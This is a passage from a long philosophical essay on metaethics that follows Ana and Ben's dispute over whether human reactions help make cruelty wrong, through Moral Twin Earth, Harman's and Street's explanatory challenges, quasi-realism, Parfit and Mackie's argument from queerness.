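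Thompson's approach also lets people argue about objectivity by arguing about grounds. One person might say that Sarah is beautiful because her features are symmetrical, and another that she is beautiful because of how she looks to someone. Ana and Ben can do the same with cruelty, if talk of grounds makes sense. Some philosophers think it doesn't, but Rosen (2010), in *Metaphysical Dependence*, defends phrases such as "depends upon", "is grounded in" and "in virtue of" as meaningful by ordinary standards. This is compatible with his earlier argument, since wrongness could be grounded in human reactions and still be objective in his sense. But he would have to take Ana and Ben's disagreement seriously if they stated it in terms of grounds.

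### How close the two views can come

LeBar, in *Response-Dependent Realism*, argues that views like Ben's may be closer to robust realism than people suppose. Some who hold such views see themselves as opponents of realism, but LeBar points out that they do not oppose the modest kind, which requires only that moral judgements can be true or false. He also thinks they can go a long way towards meeting the concerns that lead people to robust realism. Ben, for instance, can already say that whole societies make moral mistakes and that cruelty is wrong for everyone. Realists understand objectivity as independence from attitudes, but Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, develops an anti-realist account of it as "standpoint-invariance". Ben could claim this kind of objectivity if moral truths were the same from every standpoint.

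If these arguments succeed, Ana has fewer reasons to prefer her view, but it doesn't follow that the two views are the same. Two theories can imply the same verdict on every act and still differ on what makes an act wrong.

A position between them is easy to mistake for Ben's. *Moral Sentimentalism* borrows Stephen Yablo's distinction between response-dependent and response-*enabled* properties, and proposes that moral truths are response-enabled. On this view, our emotions guide our moral thinking but are not part of what makes moral claims true. Boyd and Timothy Williamson make a related point about language, which *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses. Two communities might use their words for "good" to pick out different properties, perhaps because their attitudes differ, and both could still state truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. If Ben means only that human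 feelings led us to notice cruelty, or to have a word for what is wrong with it, then he agrees with Ana about what makes it wrong, and the friend would be right that they had only been arguing about a word.

### If no definition works

If one of these definitions separates Ana's view from Ben's, they have a disagreement they can state without the word "realism", and the verbal-dispute argument fails in their case. Changing Thompson's definition to cover everyone's attitudes seems to separate the two views, though it also groups ordinary psychological facts with moral facts as Ben understands them.

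Ana and Ben stopped using the word "objective" when they tried Chalmers's method of elimination, and they still disagreed about whether human horror is part of what makes cruelty wrong. The friend might reply that "objective" is another contested word, and that they have only moved their argument from one label to the other. That would be a good reason to stop using the word if every definition of it failed, but it would not remove their disagreement.

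To show that even this disagreement is verbal, the friend would have to find an ambiguity in "part of what makes it wrong". For example, Ben might mean that horror is how people recognise wrongness, while Ana denies that wrongness consists in horror. If they cleared that up and still disagreed, the friend could say only that the phrase has no clear meaning. Ana and Ben could then look for a case where their theories have different implications, such as one where people no longer minded cruelty.

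## If humans felt differently, were all mistaken, or met other minds

Suppose someone puts a drug in the world's water supply, and within a week every human being approves of cruelty. The drug does nothing else. People know as much as before, can still imagine what a victim feels, and are still impartial. A year later some teenagers torment another dog, which suffers exactly as the first one did, and passers-by stop to applaud.

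Ana says the teenagers are acting wrongly, because the dog's suffering made the first act wrong and this dog suffers just as much. On a simple form of Ben's theory, an act is wrong if the people living at the time would recoil from it once they were informed and impartial. The drugged people are informed and impartial, and they approve, so on this theory it has become right to torment dogs.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, discusses almost the same case, in which a change in the atmosphere leads people to approve of torture, and says it seems "crazy" to conclude that torture would then be permissible. Drink clouds people's thinking and this drug doesn't, so Ben can't dismiss drugged people's judgments for the reason he would dismiss drunk people's. The example also works without a drug. In a passage that Koons quotes, Lewis imagined that human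 beings might simply have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above all else. Ben could require the people whose judgments count to be benevolent as well as informed and impartial, but he would have to explain why benevolence matters without saying that benevolent people are the ones who get morality right.

*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* brings out the problem by comparing sentences like these:

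- If our taste were different, brownies would not be sweet.
- If we were not disposed to fear lions, lions would not be frightening.
- If our moral feelings were very different, torturing people for pleasure might not be wrong.

The first two sound fine and the third does not. The paper also cites evidence that children draw a similar line. They tend to say that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it. This is weaker support than it seems, because the children were considering a change in the teacher's permission, not in everyone's feelings.

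Ben can also point out that we are judging the drugged world with undrugged feelings. We would be appalled by it whether he or Ana was right, so our reaction is poor evidence against him. But he wants his theory to capture the ordinary sense of "wrong", so if people who use the word in that sense firmly reject the third sentence, his theory has to account for that.

Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral claims express attitudes, took the third kind of sentence to voice the moral opinion that kicking dogs is wrong because of how we feel about it. He thought this opinion absurd, since kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them. Ben can't use Blackburn's answer, because his own view is close to the opinion Blackburn rejects. The paper adds that a pastry chef could similarly say that brownies are sweet because they contain sugar. Blackburn's answer therefore doesn't explain why the sentence about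 brownies sounds right and the one about torture doesn't.

### Tying "wrong" to the reactions people have now

Ben would do better to reply that "wrong" refers to what human beings *as they are now* would recoil from, wherever and whenever the act takes place. The phrase "the tree that is now the tallest in the park" works the same way. If a storm blew that tree down, another would become the tallest, but the phrase as we use it today would still pick out the fallen one. Philosophers call this move rigidifying. Wiggins built it into his account of value, which refers to the responses we actually have.

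Ben needs the word "now" as well as "actually". If someone really released the drug tomorrow, the drugged people would be actual too.

Unlike the simple theory, the repaired theory distinguishes where the act takes place from whose reactions set the standard for judging it. The table shows the verdict on tormenting a dog for each combination.

| Whose reactions set the standard | Act in our world | Act in the drugged world |
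|---|---|---|
| Ours | Wrong | Wrong |
| The drugged people's | Not wrong | Not wrong |

Under the simple theory, whether an act is wrong depends on the reactions of the people around it, so the verdict is the top-left one for our world and the bottom-right one for the drugged world. The repaired theory keeps Ben in the top row, so he can now agree with Ana that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it.

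But a drugged philosopher, Dora, can revise her own definition in the same way. By "wrong" she means what people like her would recoil from, which keeps her in the bottom row. She can say that tormenting dogs is not wrong, and that it would not become wrong even if everyone took an antidote and began to mind it. On Ben's theory, she is speaking the truth in her sense of "wrong", just as he is in his. His only objection to her row is that it isn't his, whereas Ana can object that Dora is mistaken.

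Lewis considered the same repair for his own theory of value. According to Koons, Lewis thought it did more to "hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it.

Vallentyne observes that the repair makes moral words work like "I", "here" and "now", so "abortion is wrong" could express different claims at different times. Ben could avoid this by permanently tying "wrong" to the reactions of the people who first used the word. Dora would then be mistaken after all, because she inherited the word from undrugged ancestors. But moral truth would depend on the reactions of people Ben knows almost nothing about, and he still couldn't fault a species that had approved of cruelty from the start and had coined its own word.

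### Whether the repair turns Ben into an objectivist

Vallentyne argues that theories repaired in this way are really forms of objectivism. Human beings as they are now recoil from acts because of certain features the acts have. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only such feature is causing needless suffering. Once Ben has fixed which reactions count, an act in any possible world is wrong if and only if it causes needless suffering, whether or not anyone there minds. We use the reactions only to pick out the feature, just as we can pick out water as the clear stuff in our rivers. Water is H2O, and would still be H2O if the rivers ran dry.

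If this is right, Ana and Ben agree that wrongness is the causing of needless suffering, and they differ only over how the word "wrong" came to refer to it. This would support their friend's view that they are arguing about a word.

Vallentyne's argument assumes that if two properties go together in every possible world, they are one property. Vallentyne acknowledges that this assumption fails if properties have parts arranged in a certain order, since being green and heavy would then differ from being heavy and green. Ben has a reason to reject the assumption, since he can say that causing needless suffering and being such as to horrify present-day humans always go together, but that being wrong consists only in the second. Spencer Smith also argues, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), that we should not identify response-dependent properties with their grounds. So after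 the repair, Ben must either give up the claim that horror helps to make cruelty wrong or explain how horror can do so when the wrongness no longer varies with it.

*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* recommends giving it up, using Yablo's example of the word "oval" as a model. A thing is oval if its shape would look egg-shaped to us, with our eyesight as it actually is. Eggs would still be oval if a drug made them look square. Yet a mathematician would find nothing special about the range of shapes we call oval, and we group them only because of how they look to us. Being oval is therefore response-*enabled*, not response-dependent.

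The paper compares wrongness to being oval. On its account, tormenting a dog is wrong because of the dog's pain, and our horror makes us see what this act has in common with other wrong acts. Someone who lacked our feelings could still learn which acts we call wrong, much as someone who saw shapes differently could learn to use "oval" by doing the mathematics. But she would be relying on our way of grouping the acts and would have no reason of her own to group them that way.

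If Ben accepts this, he agrees with Ana about what makes cruelty wrong, but they may still disagree about Dora. Her feelings lead her to group acts differently than we do, and on the response-enabled view a purely detached inquirer would find neither grouping more natural. Ana thinks that, of the two groupings, only ours marks something that matters, however natural either may be.

### Moral Twin Earth

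Dora began with our word, but Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons ask what happens when two communities have never had any contact. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where people call the clear liquid in their rivers "water" but it is a different chemical from H2O. Putnam concluded that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H2O. If an astronaut from Earth says "this isn't water" and a local says "yes, it is", both are right.

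On Moral Twin Earth the chemistry is the same, but the moral words track different things. Our use of "right" tracks the acts with the best consequences, while theirs tracks obedience to certain duties. The inhabitants otherwise use moral words as we do. They reason about people's well-being, and usually treat what is "right" as the most important consideration in deciding what to do. Suppose one of them meets an Earthling on the footbridge in the trolley problem. The Earthling says it is right to push the large man to save five people, and the Twin Earthling says it isn't. If "right" worked like "water", both could be speaking truly about different things. Horgan and Timmons think the two are plainly disagreeing, and conclude that "right" does not work like "water".

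Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, similarly imagine humans and Martians who would settle on different moral theories even after ideal reflection. The two species learn each other's languages, trade, and argue about morals. Horgan and Timmons call a theory "chauvinistic" if it builds human standards into the meaning of moral words and so implies that the arguers are talking past each other. They suspect that some humans would also still disagree after ideal reflection. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether governments may tax people to pay for welfare, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more reflection would have led the two to agree.

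Their original target was Richard Boyd's theory that a moral word refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it. Sean Holland later extended the argument to theories like Ben's. Suppose that the number of deaths moves Earthlings more, and the shove horrifies Twin Earthlings more. On Ben's repaired theory, what each community's moral word refers to depends on that community's own reactions, so both speakers on the footbridge may be right. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that Holland's extension works only against theories that tie moral value directly to responses, but Ben's theory seems to be one of these.

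Ana can say that the two speakers disagree about the same property, but she then has to explain how both words came to refer to it when the two communities apply them to different acts. Horgan and Timmons do not think that realists who identify moral properties with natural ones can explain this. They favour views on which there are no moral facts for the words to refer to.

One response is to distrust the intuition that the speakers disagree. Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, points out that Putnam changed only the make-up of a liquid, whereas Horgan and Timmons change a whole set of moral properties. People also find it harder to be detached about morality than about water. The story also encourages readers to answer two questions together: whether the words refer to the same thing, and whether the speakers disagree. Geirsson's own intuition is that the words refer to different properties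 but the speakers still disagree.

This suggests a more interesting reply, that people can disagree even when their words differ in meaning. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* contrasts two examples. In the first, a visitor from another world says that it is fine to torture puppies, but in his language "torture" means "play with". He and his horrified listener don't disagree. In the second, he says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". They still misunderstand each other, but they do disagree, because he approves of torturing people who can talk and she doesn't.

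Elliott and Isserow think Moral Twin Earth is more like the second example. If an Earthling calls giving to charity "obligatory" and a visitor denies it, each may be right in their own sense of the word. But since both communities connect the word with weighty reasons, the two probably also disagree about whether people have weighty reasons, beyond self-interest, to give, and they can state that disagreement without using a moral word.

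The reply is less help with Ben and Dora. If Ben thinks that reasons depend on reactions too, then "reason" will have two rows in the table, just as "wrong" does. Elliott and Isserow answer a version of this worry by saying that two such communities would probably still make incompatible claims about the world outside ethics, such as how people behave or what moves them. But Ben and Dora agree about the dog's pain and about how everyone feels. The only clear conflict left is between their aims, since he wants to stop the teenagers and she wants to cheer them on. Some philosophers think that conflicting attitudes are enough to explain why people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth seem to disagree. That may be right, but two people can want incompatible things without either being mistaken, and Ana claims that Dora is mistaken.

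The story may also be incoherent. Elliott and Isserow note that the more alike the two communities' moral words are, the more likely the words are to refer to the same property, but as the words become less alike, it becomes less plausible that the communities disagree. If visitors called an act "right" only when it was good exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about exercise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters are a case of this second kind. In his 2008 story about whether a clever AI would automatically share its makers' values, they care above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Readers can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers, though the pebble-sorters never do. In Yudkowsky's view they have no moral disagreement with us, because they are asking which heaps are prime rather than what is right. Dora is much closer to the Twin Earthlings.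 She still feels guilty about stealing, keeps her promises and blames people who don't, and she differs from us only about cruelty, so it is harder to believe that she is simply talking about something other than morality.

### Whether everyone could be wrong

Ana and Ben both think all of humanity could be wrong about something today. If everyone alive accepted slavery out of ignorance or self-interest, Ben could still say they were mistaken. Vallentyne counts this as an attraction of theories like Ben's, which allow for error "both individually and collectively".

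Ana and Ben disagree about people who have already corrected their reactions. Suppose that humans learned everything there is to know about shrimp, including that they suffer when boiled alive, and considered the matter with perfect impartiality, but nobody minded. Ben would conclude that boiling shrimp alive is not wrong. Ana would say that it might still be wrong, and that humans might be incapable of caring about it.

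Koons's criticism of ideal conditions makes this possibility less remote. Koons thinks it is a myth that people have "innocent" dispositions, untouched by upbringing, which ideal conditions would reveal. Someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating meat when fully informed, and someone without that commitment might not. Koons uses this to argue that idealised people would disagree, but it is also a reason to be cautious about any agreement among them. If every human culture brought up its children to think of shrimp as food, fully informed people might all be unmoved because of their upbringing, and Ben would have to count what they felt as the moral truth.

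He can reply that Ana's possibility makes no practical difference, because any argument that could convince us that boiling shrimp is wrong would also convince informed and impartial people, so we could never discover that they were mistaken. Ana can accept this and say that there may be truths we can't discover. But she then has to admit that even our most careful moral beliefs could be false without anyone ever being able to tell.

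The same difference affects how each can explain moral progress. Both think the abolition of slavery was progress and not just a change of fashion. Ana thinks people came closer to a truth that had held all along, while Ben thinks their actual reactions came closer to the ones they would have had if informed and impartial. When people improve by learning more or becoming less biased, Ana and Ben agree about who has improved.

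Ana's and Ben's views differ when the human capacity for feeling changes. A drug with the opposite effect to Dora's might make everyone care deeply about shrimp. Ana could call the result an improvement if the shrimp's suffering had always mattered. On the simple form of Ben's theory, the standard would change along with the people, so they would have been right not to care before and would be right to care afterwards. On the repaired theory, the standard depends on our idealised reactions as we are now. If those reactions do not condemn boiling shrimp, people who later came to condemn it would be wrong by our standard, however much more sympathetic they had become. Ben could therefore never say that human beings might improve by acquiring a new kind of moral feeling.

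The repair also makes it harder for Ben to judge people in the past. If "wrong" refers to people's reactions at the time of speaking, a slaveholder who said "slavery isn't wrong" in 1700 was using the standard of 1700. Ben can still say that the slaveholder was mistaken, provided that people in 1700 would have recoiled from slavery if they had been informed and impartial. That kind of claim is plausible for people three centuries ago but less certain for people throughout human history. Where it fails, Ben has to say that earlier people had a different standard, not that they knew less.

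### Dividing "wrong" in two

Ana and Ben can use Chalmers's subscripts again to find out which of these differences are about words. They can use "wrong1" for what present-day humans would recoil from if informed and impartial, and "wrong2" for what Dora's people would recoil from under the same conditions. Everyone, including Dora, can agree that tormenting a dog in the drugged world is wrong1 and not wrong2.

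The simple and repaired forms of Ben's theory differ only in what they take "wrong" to mean. Their supporters agree about how people in each world feel and what each standard implies. They disagree about which standard determines whether acts in the drugged world count as "wrong" in English, and they could settle that by studying how English speakers use the word. So when Ana and a defender of the simple theory give opposite verdicts on the drugged teenagers, they may disagree only about a word.

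After the repair, Ana and Ben give the same verdict, but they still disagree about whether our standard has anything in its favour besides being ours. Ben thinks it doesn't, and that Dora has made no mistake in following hers. Ana thinks Dora has missed something about the dog, and that human beings could miss something similar however well they reflected. The friend might ask Ana to say what Dora has missed without using the word "wrong". If Ana answers that the dog's pain gives Dora a reason to stop the teenagers, whatever Dora feels, Ben can deny it, and they are no longer arguing about what "wrong" means.

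## What explains the shared reactions

If Dora has missed something about the dog, Ana and Ben presumably noticed it, and that should be part of why they were horrified. So Ana may say that cruelty horrifies people partly because it is wrong. Ben explains the horror by evolution, upbringing and social life, and sees no need to add that the cruelty really was wrong.

### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman used a similar case in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). You turn a corner, see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately think that this is wrong. Harman compared you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, because the proton made the trail. Harman argued that we can explain your thought with only the burning cat and facts about your psychology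 and upbringing. You would have had the same thought whether or not there were any moral facts, so the thought is no evidence for them.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that people often explain events by moral facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* reports, many think that Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, and that he would not have done it if he had not been depraved. We can apply the same test to the cat. If the children's act had not been wrong, something else about it would have had to be different. Perhaps the cat would already have been dead and the children cremating it. You would then probably not have thought the act wrong, so your belief does seem to depend on whether it was wrong.

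Harman answered that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose a cyclist rides into a tree. If the tree had cast no shadow, there would probably have been no tree and no crash, but the shadow didn't cause the crash. Wrongness could likewise accompany the cat's suffering without helping to cause your horror.

But anyone who trusts their own moral judgement has a reason to resist Harman. Geoffrey Brennan and Sayre-McCord argued in 2016 that if a belief is justified only when it is sensitive to the truth, people who think their moral beliefs are justified must think that the moral facts partly explain those beliefs. This applies to Ben as well as Ana, since he doesn't think he is right about the dog by luck.

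### How little Ben's wrongness explains

If an act's wrongness is its power to horrify informed and impartial people, as Ben's theory holds, then saying that Ana and Ben were horrified because the act was wrong explains little. A medical student in a play by Molière gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to send people to sleep.

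Explaining their horror by the act's wrongness implies that the horror was not a personal quirk, just as the student's answer implies that the patient didn't nod off from boredom. It might also explain a trend, such as why opposition to slavery grew as people learned more about it. But to find out why the act horrifies people, we have to look at the dog's pain and at how human beings come to care about pain. Ben can accept this, because he said that the horror helps to make the act wrong, not that the wrongness causes the horror.

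Ana's answer should depend on what she thinks wrongness is. If she is a naturalist, she may hold that wrongness is the causing of needless suffering. Wrongness then explains as much as the suffering does, and Ben already agrees that the suffering causes the horror. If she is a non-naturalist, she thinks wrongness is a further fact, not identical to any fact science could study, and she will probably say that it causes nothing. Either way, she can accept Ben's whole account of how people came to abhor cruelty.

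So they don't have to disagree about the third question. They disagree about causes only if Ana thinks that the wrongness, and not just the suffering, helps cause the horror. That claim is hard to defend, but if she gives it up, she has to explain why people's moral beliefs are ever right.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that people like Ana can't explain this. Her targets are philosophers who think some truths about what is good, right or worth doing don't depend on any of our evaluative attitudes (desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about value).

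Street first claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People in very different cultures think they have reason to look after their children, return favours and shun those who deliberately harm them. Creatures who thought that a favour called for an injury in return, or that kinship was a reason to attack someone, would have left few descendants. Street thinks that evolution influenced our moral judgements indirectly, by shaping cruder tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, which influenced the judgements people later put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males, we would probably have different considered views about infanticide. Street admits that the details are speculative, and asks what would follow if the outline is right.

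Ana must then say how this influence is related to the moral truth. If she says there is no relation, selection pushed people's values in directions unrelated to what is really valuable. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. Ana could reply that people have been correcting their values for centuries by reasoning about morality. Street answers that we can assess some of our values only by relying on other values. If nearly all of them started out wrong, the ones we use to make corrections are probably wrong too.

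Suppose Ana says instead that selection pushed people *towards* the truth. Street thinks Ana must then hold that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Street calls this scientific hypothesis the tracking account. It competes with a simpler one, the adaptive link account, on which parents who valued their children looked after them, and children with attentive parents were more likely to survive. This explains why people value their children, whether or not children are in fact valuable.

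Street thinks the tracking account is worse than the adaptive link account in three ways. It posits moral truths that the adaptive link account doesn't need. It is obscure, because it is hard to see how noticing an independent moral truth would help an animal survive, as noticing a fire would. It also explains less. For example, people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The adaptive link account explains this as easily as it explains parental love, but few defenders of the tracking account would want to say that people acquired the tendency because outsiders really do matter less.

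Ana may think that pain is an exception, since it seems obviously bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes the sensation enjoyable. The patient still has good reasons to let the leg heal, but the sensation itself is no longer plausibly one of them. Street concludes that pain is bad at least partly because the creature that feels it minds it. Ana can agree, since minding pain is the dog's attitude to its own sensation, not anyone's attitude to cruelty. But Street can still ask how Ana knows that it matters morally whether a dog minds something, since evolution helped shape that belief too.

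### A third factor

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that all three objections to it fail. A more popular reply doesn't rely on the tracking account. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a blog that worked through Enoch's version of this reply, the problem he faced is that robust realists have to explain why our moral beliefs coincide with moral truths that are independent of our judgements and have no causal powers.

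Two things can match without either causing the other, if a third thing explains both. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, gives an example. You tell me that you intend to stay at home tomorrow, so I believe you will, and you do. Your intention explains both my belief and your staying at home. My belief didn't keep you there, and your staying there didn't cause a belief I formed the day before.

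In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch's third factor is survival. Selection favoured evaluative beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, and survival is at least usually good. So selection tended to give people true beliefs about what is good, although the goodness itself never caused any beliefs.

Ana could give a similar explanation based on suffering. Parents who couldn't bear to hear a child cry probably left more descendants, and the horror people feel when someone hurts a dog may be a by-product of the same sensitivity. On her view, suffering also makes it wrong to hurt a child or a dog for no reason. If suffering both causes the horror and makes the act wrong, it would be no coincidence that people are horrified by wrong acts.

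Berker finds two answers to this in Street's work. One is that the dilemma also applies to the belief Ana's story relies on, that suffering makes acts wrong. She has to say how evolution's influence on *that* belief is related to the truth.

The other is that such replies are "trivially question-begging". Street thinks that third-factor replies are like the reasoning of someone who wonders whether their eyesight is reliable and argues that there are six chairs in the room, that evolution gave them eyesight that shows six chairs, and that their eyesight must therefore be reliable. A better argument would be that animals that couldn't see what was in front of them tended to bump into obstacles or get eaten by predators. This also relies on things people have learned through their senses, but it explains why accurate eyesight would have been useful.

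A species that had evolved to enjoy cruelty could illustrate her point. Its philosophers might say that cruelty had kept their ancestors strong, that strength makes an act right, and that evolution had therefore led them to the moral truth. Ana would say they are wrong about what makes acts right, and she may be correct. But each side's explanation would reassure only people who already shared its values.

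### Whether Ben escapes

Ben doesn't need a third factor. If he is right, human beings recoil from wrong acts because an act's wrongness consists in the fact that they would recoil from it if informed and impartial. Whatever evolution had led people to recoil from under those conditions would have been wrong. Street accepts a theory of this general kind, writing that "valuing was (and still is) prior to value". Such a theory still allows for mistakes, and an evolved tendency to mistreat outsiders could be one.

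Berker doubts that theories like Street's avoid the problem so easily. On Street's own theory, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's judgements. This could explain why I am usually right about my own reasons, but not why I am right about yours, since yours depend on *your* judgements. Berker thinks it would not help to reply that evolution has made us judge alike, because people disagree too much and because this would not explain how we could be right about the reasons of creatures with a different evolutionary history. Ben can avoid the problem about other creatures by judging every act by human reactions. But he does need people to react alike, because his own horror is good evidence that an act is wrong only if informed and impartial people would typically share it. He can be more confident of this about the dog than about the stolen sheep.

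Berker also argues that Street's side faces the same dilemma about its account of what makes acts wrong. Ana says that suffering makes cruelty wrong, while Ben says that human reactions do. If Street can ask Ana how she knows this, Berker can ask Ben the same question. Street replies that her theory does not depend on any particular values, since an alien with very different ones could reach it from the same evidence. But her theory seems to imply that a perfectly consistent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun, and Street devotes an article to arguing that this is less counterintuitive than it sounds. Berker points out that an alien whose firmest conviction was that Caligula had no such reason would reject the theory. On this point, Street and the objectivist seem to be in much the same position.

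Even so, the exchange counts against their friend's claim that Ana and Ben are describing the same view in different words. Ana has to find something that connects people's horror at cruelty with a wrongness that doesn't depend on that horror, whereas Ben's theory already includes the connection. If their views were the same, they would not need different explanations of why people are so often right about cruelty.

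### Expressivists who talk like realists

Ana and Ben's friend might find a better example in the dispute between realists and expressivists. An expressivist of Ayer's kind could not easily call it *true* that cruelty is wrong. Simon Blackburn tried to show, in a programme he called quasi-realism, that expressivists are entitled to talk as realists do.

Quasi-realists rely on minimalism about truth, the view that someone who says "it is true that cruelty is wrong" is only saying that cruelty is wrong. If the shorter sentence expresses disapproval, so does the longer one. Quasi-realists can treat "it is a fact that" and "I believe that" in much the same way. They can even say that cruelty would be wrong if everyone approved of it, since people who say this are expressing disapproval of cruelty in worlds like Dora's.

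Ana and Ben disagreed earlier about the sentence "part of what makes cruelty wrong is that human beings recoil from it", which Ana rejects. Blackburn rejects it too, because he thinks it expresses a bad moral view. So the sentence separates Ana from Ben, who agrees with her that there are moral facts, but not from Blackburn, who started out by explaining moral claims without moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* asks whether quasi-realism has collapsed into the robust realism it was meant to oppose.

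Jamie Dreier named this problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004. He proposed that the two sides differ in how they explain what it is to have a moral belief. Harman and Street asked what *causes* people to believe that cruelty is wrong, but Dreier asked what having that belief consists in. Realists answer by mentioning wrongness, the property that the belief is about. Expressivists mention only attitudes such as disapproval, and then explain why it is natural to call someone with those attitudes a believer.

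| | What believing that cruelty is wrong consists in | What wrongness is |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivist | Disapproving of cruelty in a certain way | Plays no part in explaining the belief |
| Ben | Taking cruelty to have the property of wrongness | A power to horrify informed and impartial human beings |
| Ana | Taking cruelty to have the property of wrongness | A property that does not depend on anyone's reactions to cruelty |

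Dreier's test groups Ben with Ana, which fits Ben's claim to be a minimal realist. To distinguish their views, we must also ask what wrongness is, and that returns us to the sentence they already disagreed about.

The test has its own difficulties. People can falsely believe that it is wrong to eat with the left hand, and their belief then corresponds to no moral fact. Error theorists also explain moral beliefs without supposing that anything is wrong, yet they are not expressivists. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, calls Dreier's proposal "almost correct" and amends it. Dreier himself later allowed, in *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), that different ways of drawing the line are best for different purposes.

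Kramer (2017) goes further in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, arguing that the two positions are compatible. On his account, expressivism properly understood is a theory of what people are doing when they talk about morality, while the claim that morality is objective is itself a moral claim. An expressivist of this kind could accept Ana's view of cruelty without contradiction, but Ben could not, because he disagrees with her about cruelty itself and not just about moral talk.

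### Parfit's reconciliation

Derek Parfit attempted the most ambitious reconciliation in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). He believed that there are irreducibly normative truths, which are truths about what people ought to do or have reason to want that are not also facts about the natural world. Two of the philosophers he hoped to agree with seemed to deny this. Allan Gibbard is an expressivist who explains judgements about what to do as something like plans. Peter Railton is a naturalist who, in Street's summary, identifies a person's good with what that person would want to want if fully informed.

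Parfit thought that the normative truths he believed in, like mathematical ones, did not require any strange additional part of reality. He called this view "non-realist cognitivism", which shows how little the word "realism" can settle. He argued that once he had made this clear, he and Gibbard could each accept the other's main claim. He also argued that Railton had widened his naturalism enough that he and Railton no longer deeply disagreed.

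Critics of positions like Parfit's, which T. M. Scanlon and Ronald Dworkin also defended, think this leaves too much unexplained. Philosophers like Parfit reject both the expressivist's and the robust realist's explanations of moral thinking, and the critics ask what explanation they would give instead. By Dreier's test, Parfit and Gibbard still disagree if Gibbard explains normative beliefs as plans and Parfit explains them by the truths they are about. Parfit also still has to answer Street's challenge and explain why people's beliefs match truths that have no effect on them.

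Even if Parfit succeeded, that would not show that the three had been arguing only about words. By his own account, Railton had widened his view by accepting further claims, and a merely verbal dispute can end without anyone doing that. Ana and Ben could end their dispute in Parfit's way only if one of them came to a new view about whether human horror helps to make cruelty wrong.

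## Whether moral claims bind those who do not share the reactions

Leo is the teenager who would feel nothing at the dog's howls however long he thought about them. He knows that the dog is in pain and that nobody will ever punish him. Ana says that the dog's pain gives Leo a reason to stop, whatever he feels. Ben has to decide whether he can say the same.

Ben can at least say that Leo is acting wrongly, provided that a reaction can count as shared even if one person doesn't feel it. But Leo may accept that most people would recoil from what he is doing, agree to call it "wrong" for that reason, and still ask what that has to do with him.

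In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, and cheats only when he can profit without doing society much harm. Hume admitted that it would be difficult to convince the knave, because someone whose heart does not rebel at the thought of cheating has lost a considerable motive for being honest. Hume addressed his answer to people who value their integrity and peace of mind. They will think that the knave has given up something precious for worthless trinkets.

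Ben could answer Leo in the same way, by saying that most people have a reason not to be cruel because they would hate being cruel, but this gives Leo himself no reason. Street accepts a similar conclusion about the perfectly consistent Caligula, but replies that readers tend to picture a cruel human being, who would almost certainly have other values that count against torture. Someone with no such values would be very alien, and we would still have every reason to stop him.

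Street's article also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of her versions, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he arranged. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, so he is much stranger than someone with one odd preference. Leo may also be harder to imagine than he seems. If he minds anyone's pain at all, Ben can ask him why this dog's pain is different. But if Leo has no such feelings, Ben must choose between the two answers below.

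| | Is Leo acting wrongly? | Does he have a reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes, because the dog is in pain |
| Ben, if reasons depend on each person's own attitudes | Yes | No |
| Ben, if reasons depend on shared human reactions | Yes | Yes, because informed and impartial people would recoil |

If Ben gives the first answer, he and Ana disagree about whether Leo has a reason, and they can state that disagreement without the word "realism". If he gives the second, they agree that Leo has a reason but disagree about what makes it a reason.

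### Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie thought that reasons of the kind Ana believes in would be too strange to exist. He called this the argument from queerness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce explains how Mackie sometimes put it in terms of reasons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If morality requires people to do something, they have a reason to do it.
2. Morality requires people to do some things whether or not this serves any of their desires or purposes.
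3. So if moral claims are true, some reasons do not depend on people's desires or purposes.
4. There are no such reasons.
5. So the moral claims that imply them are not true.

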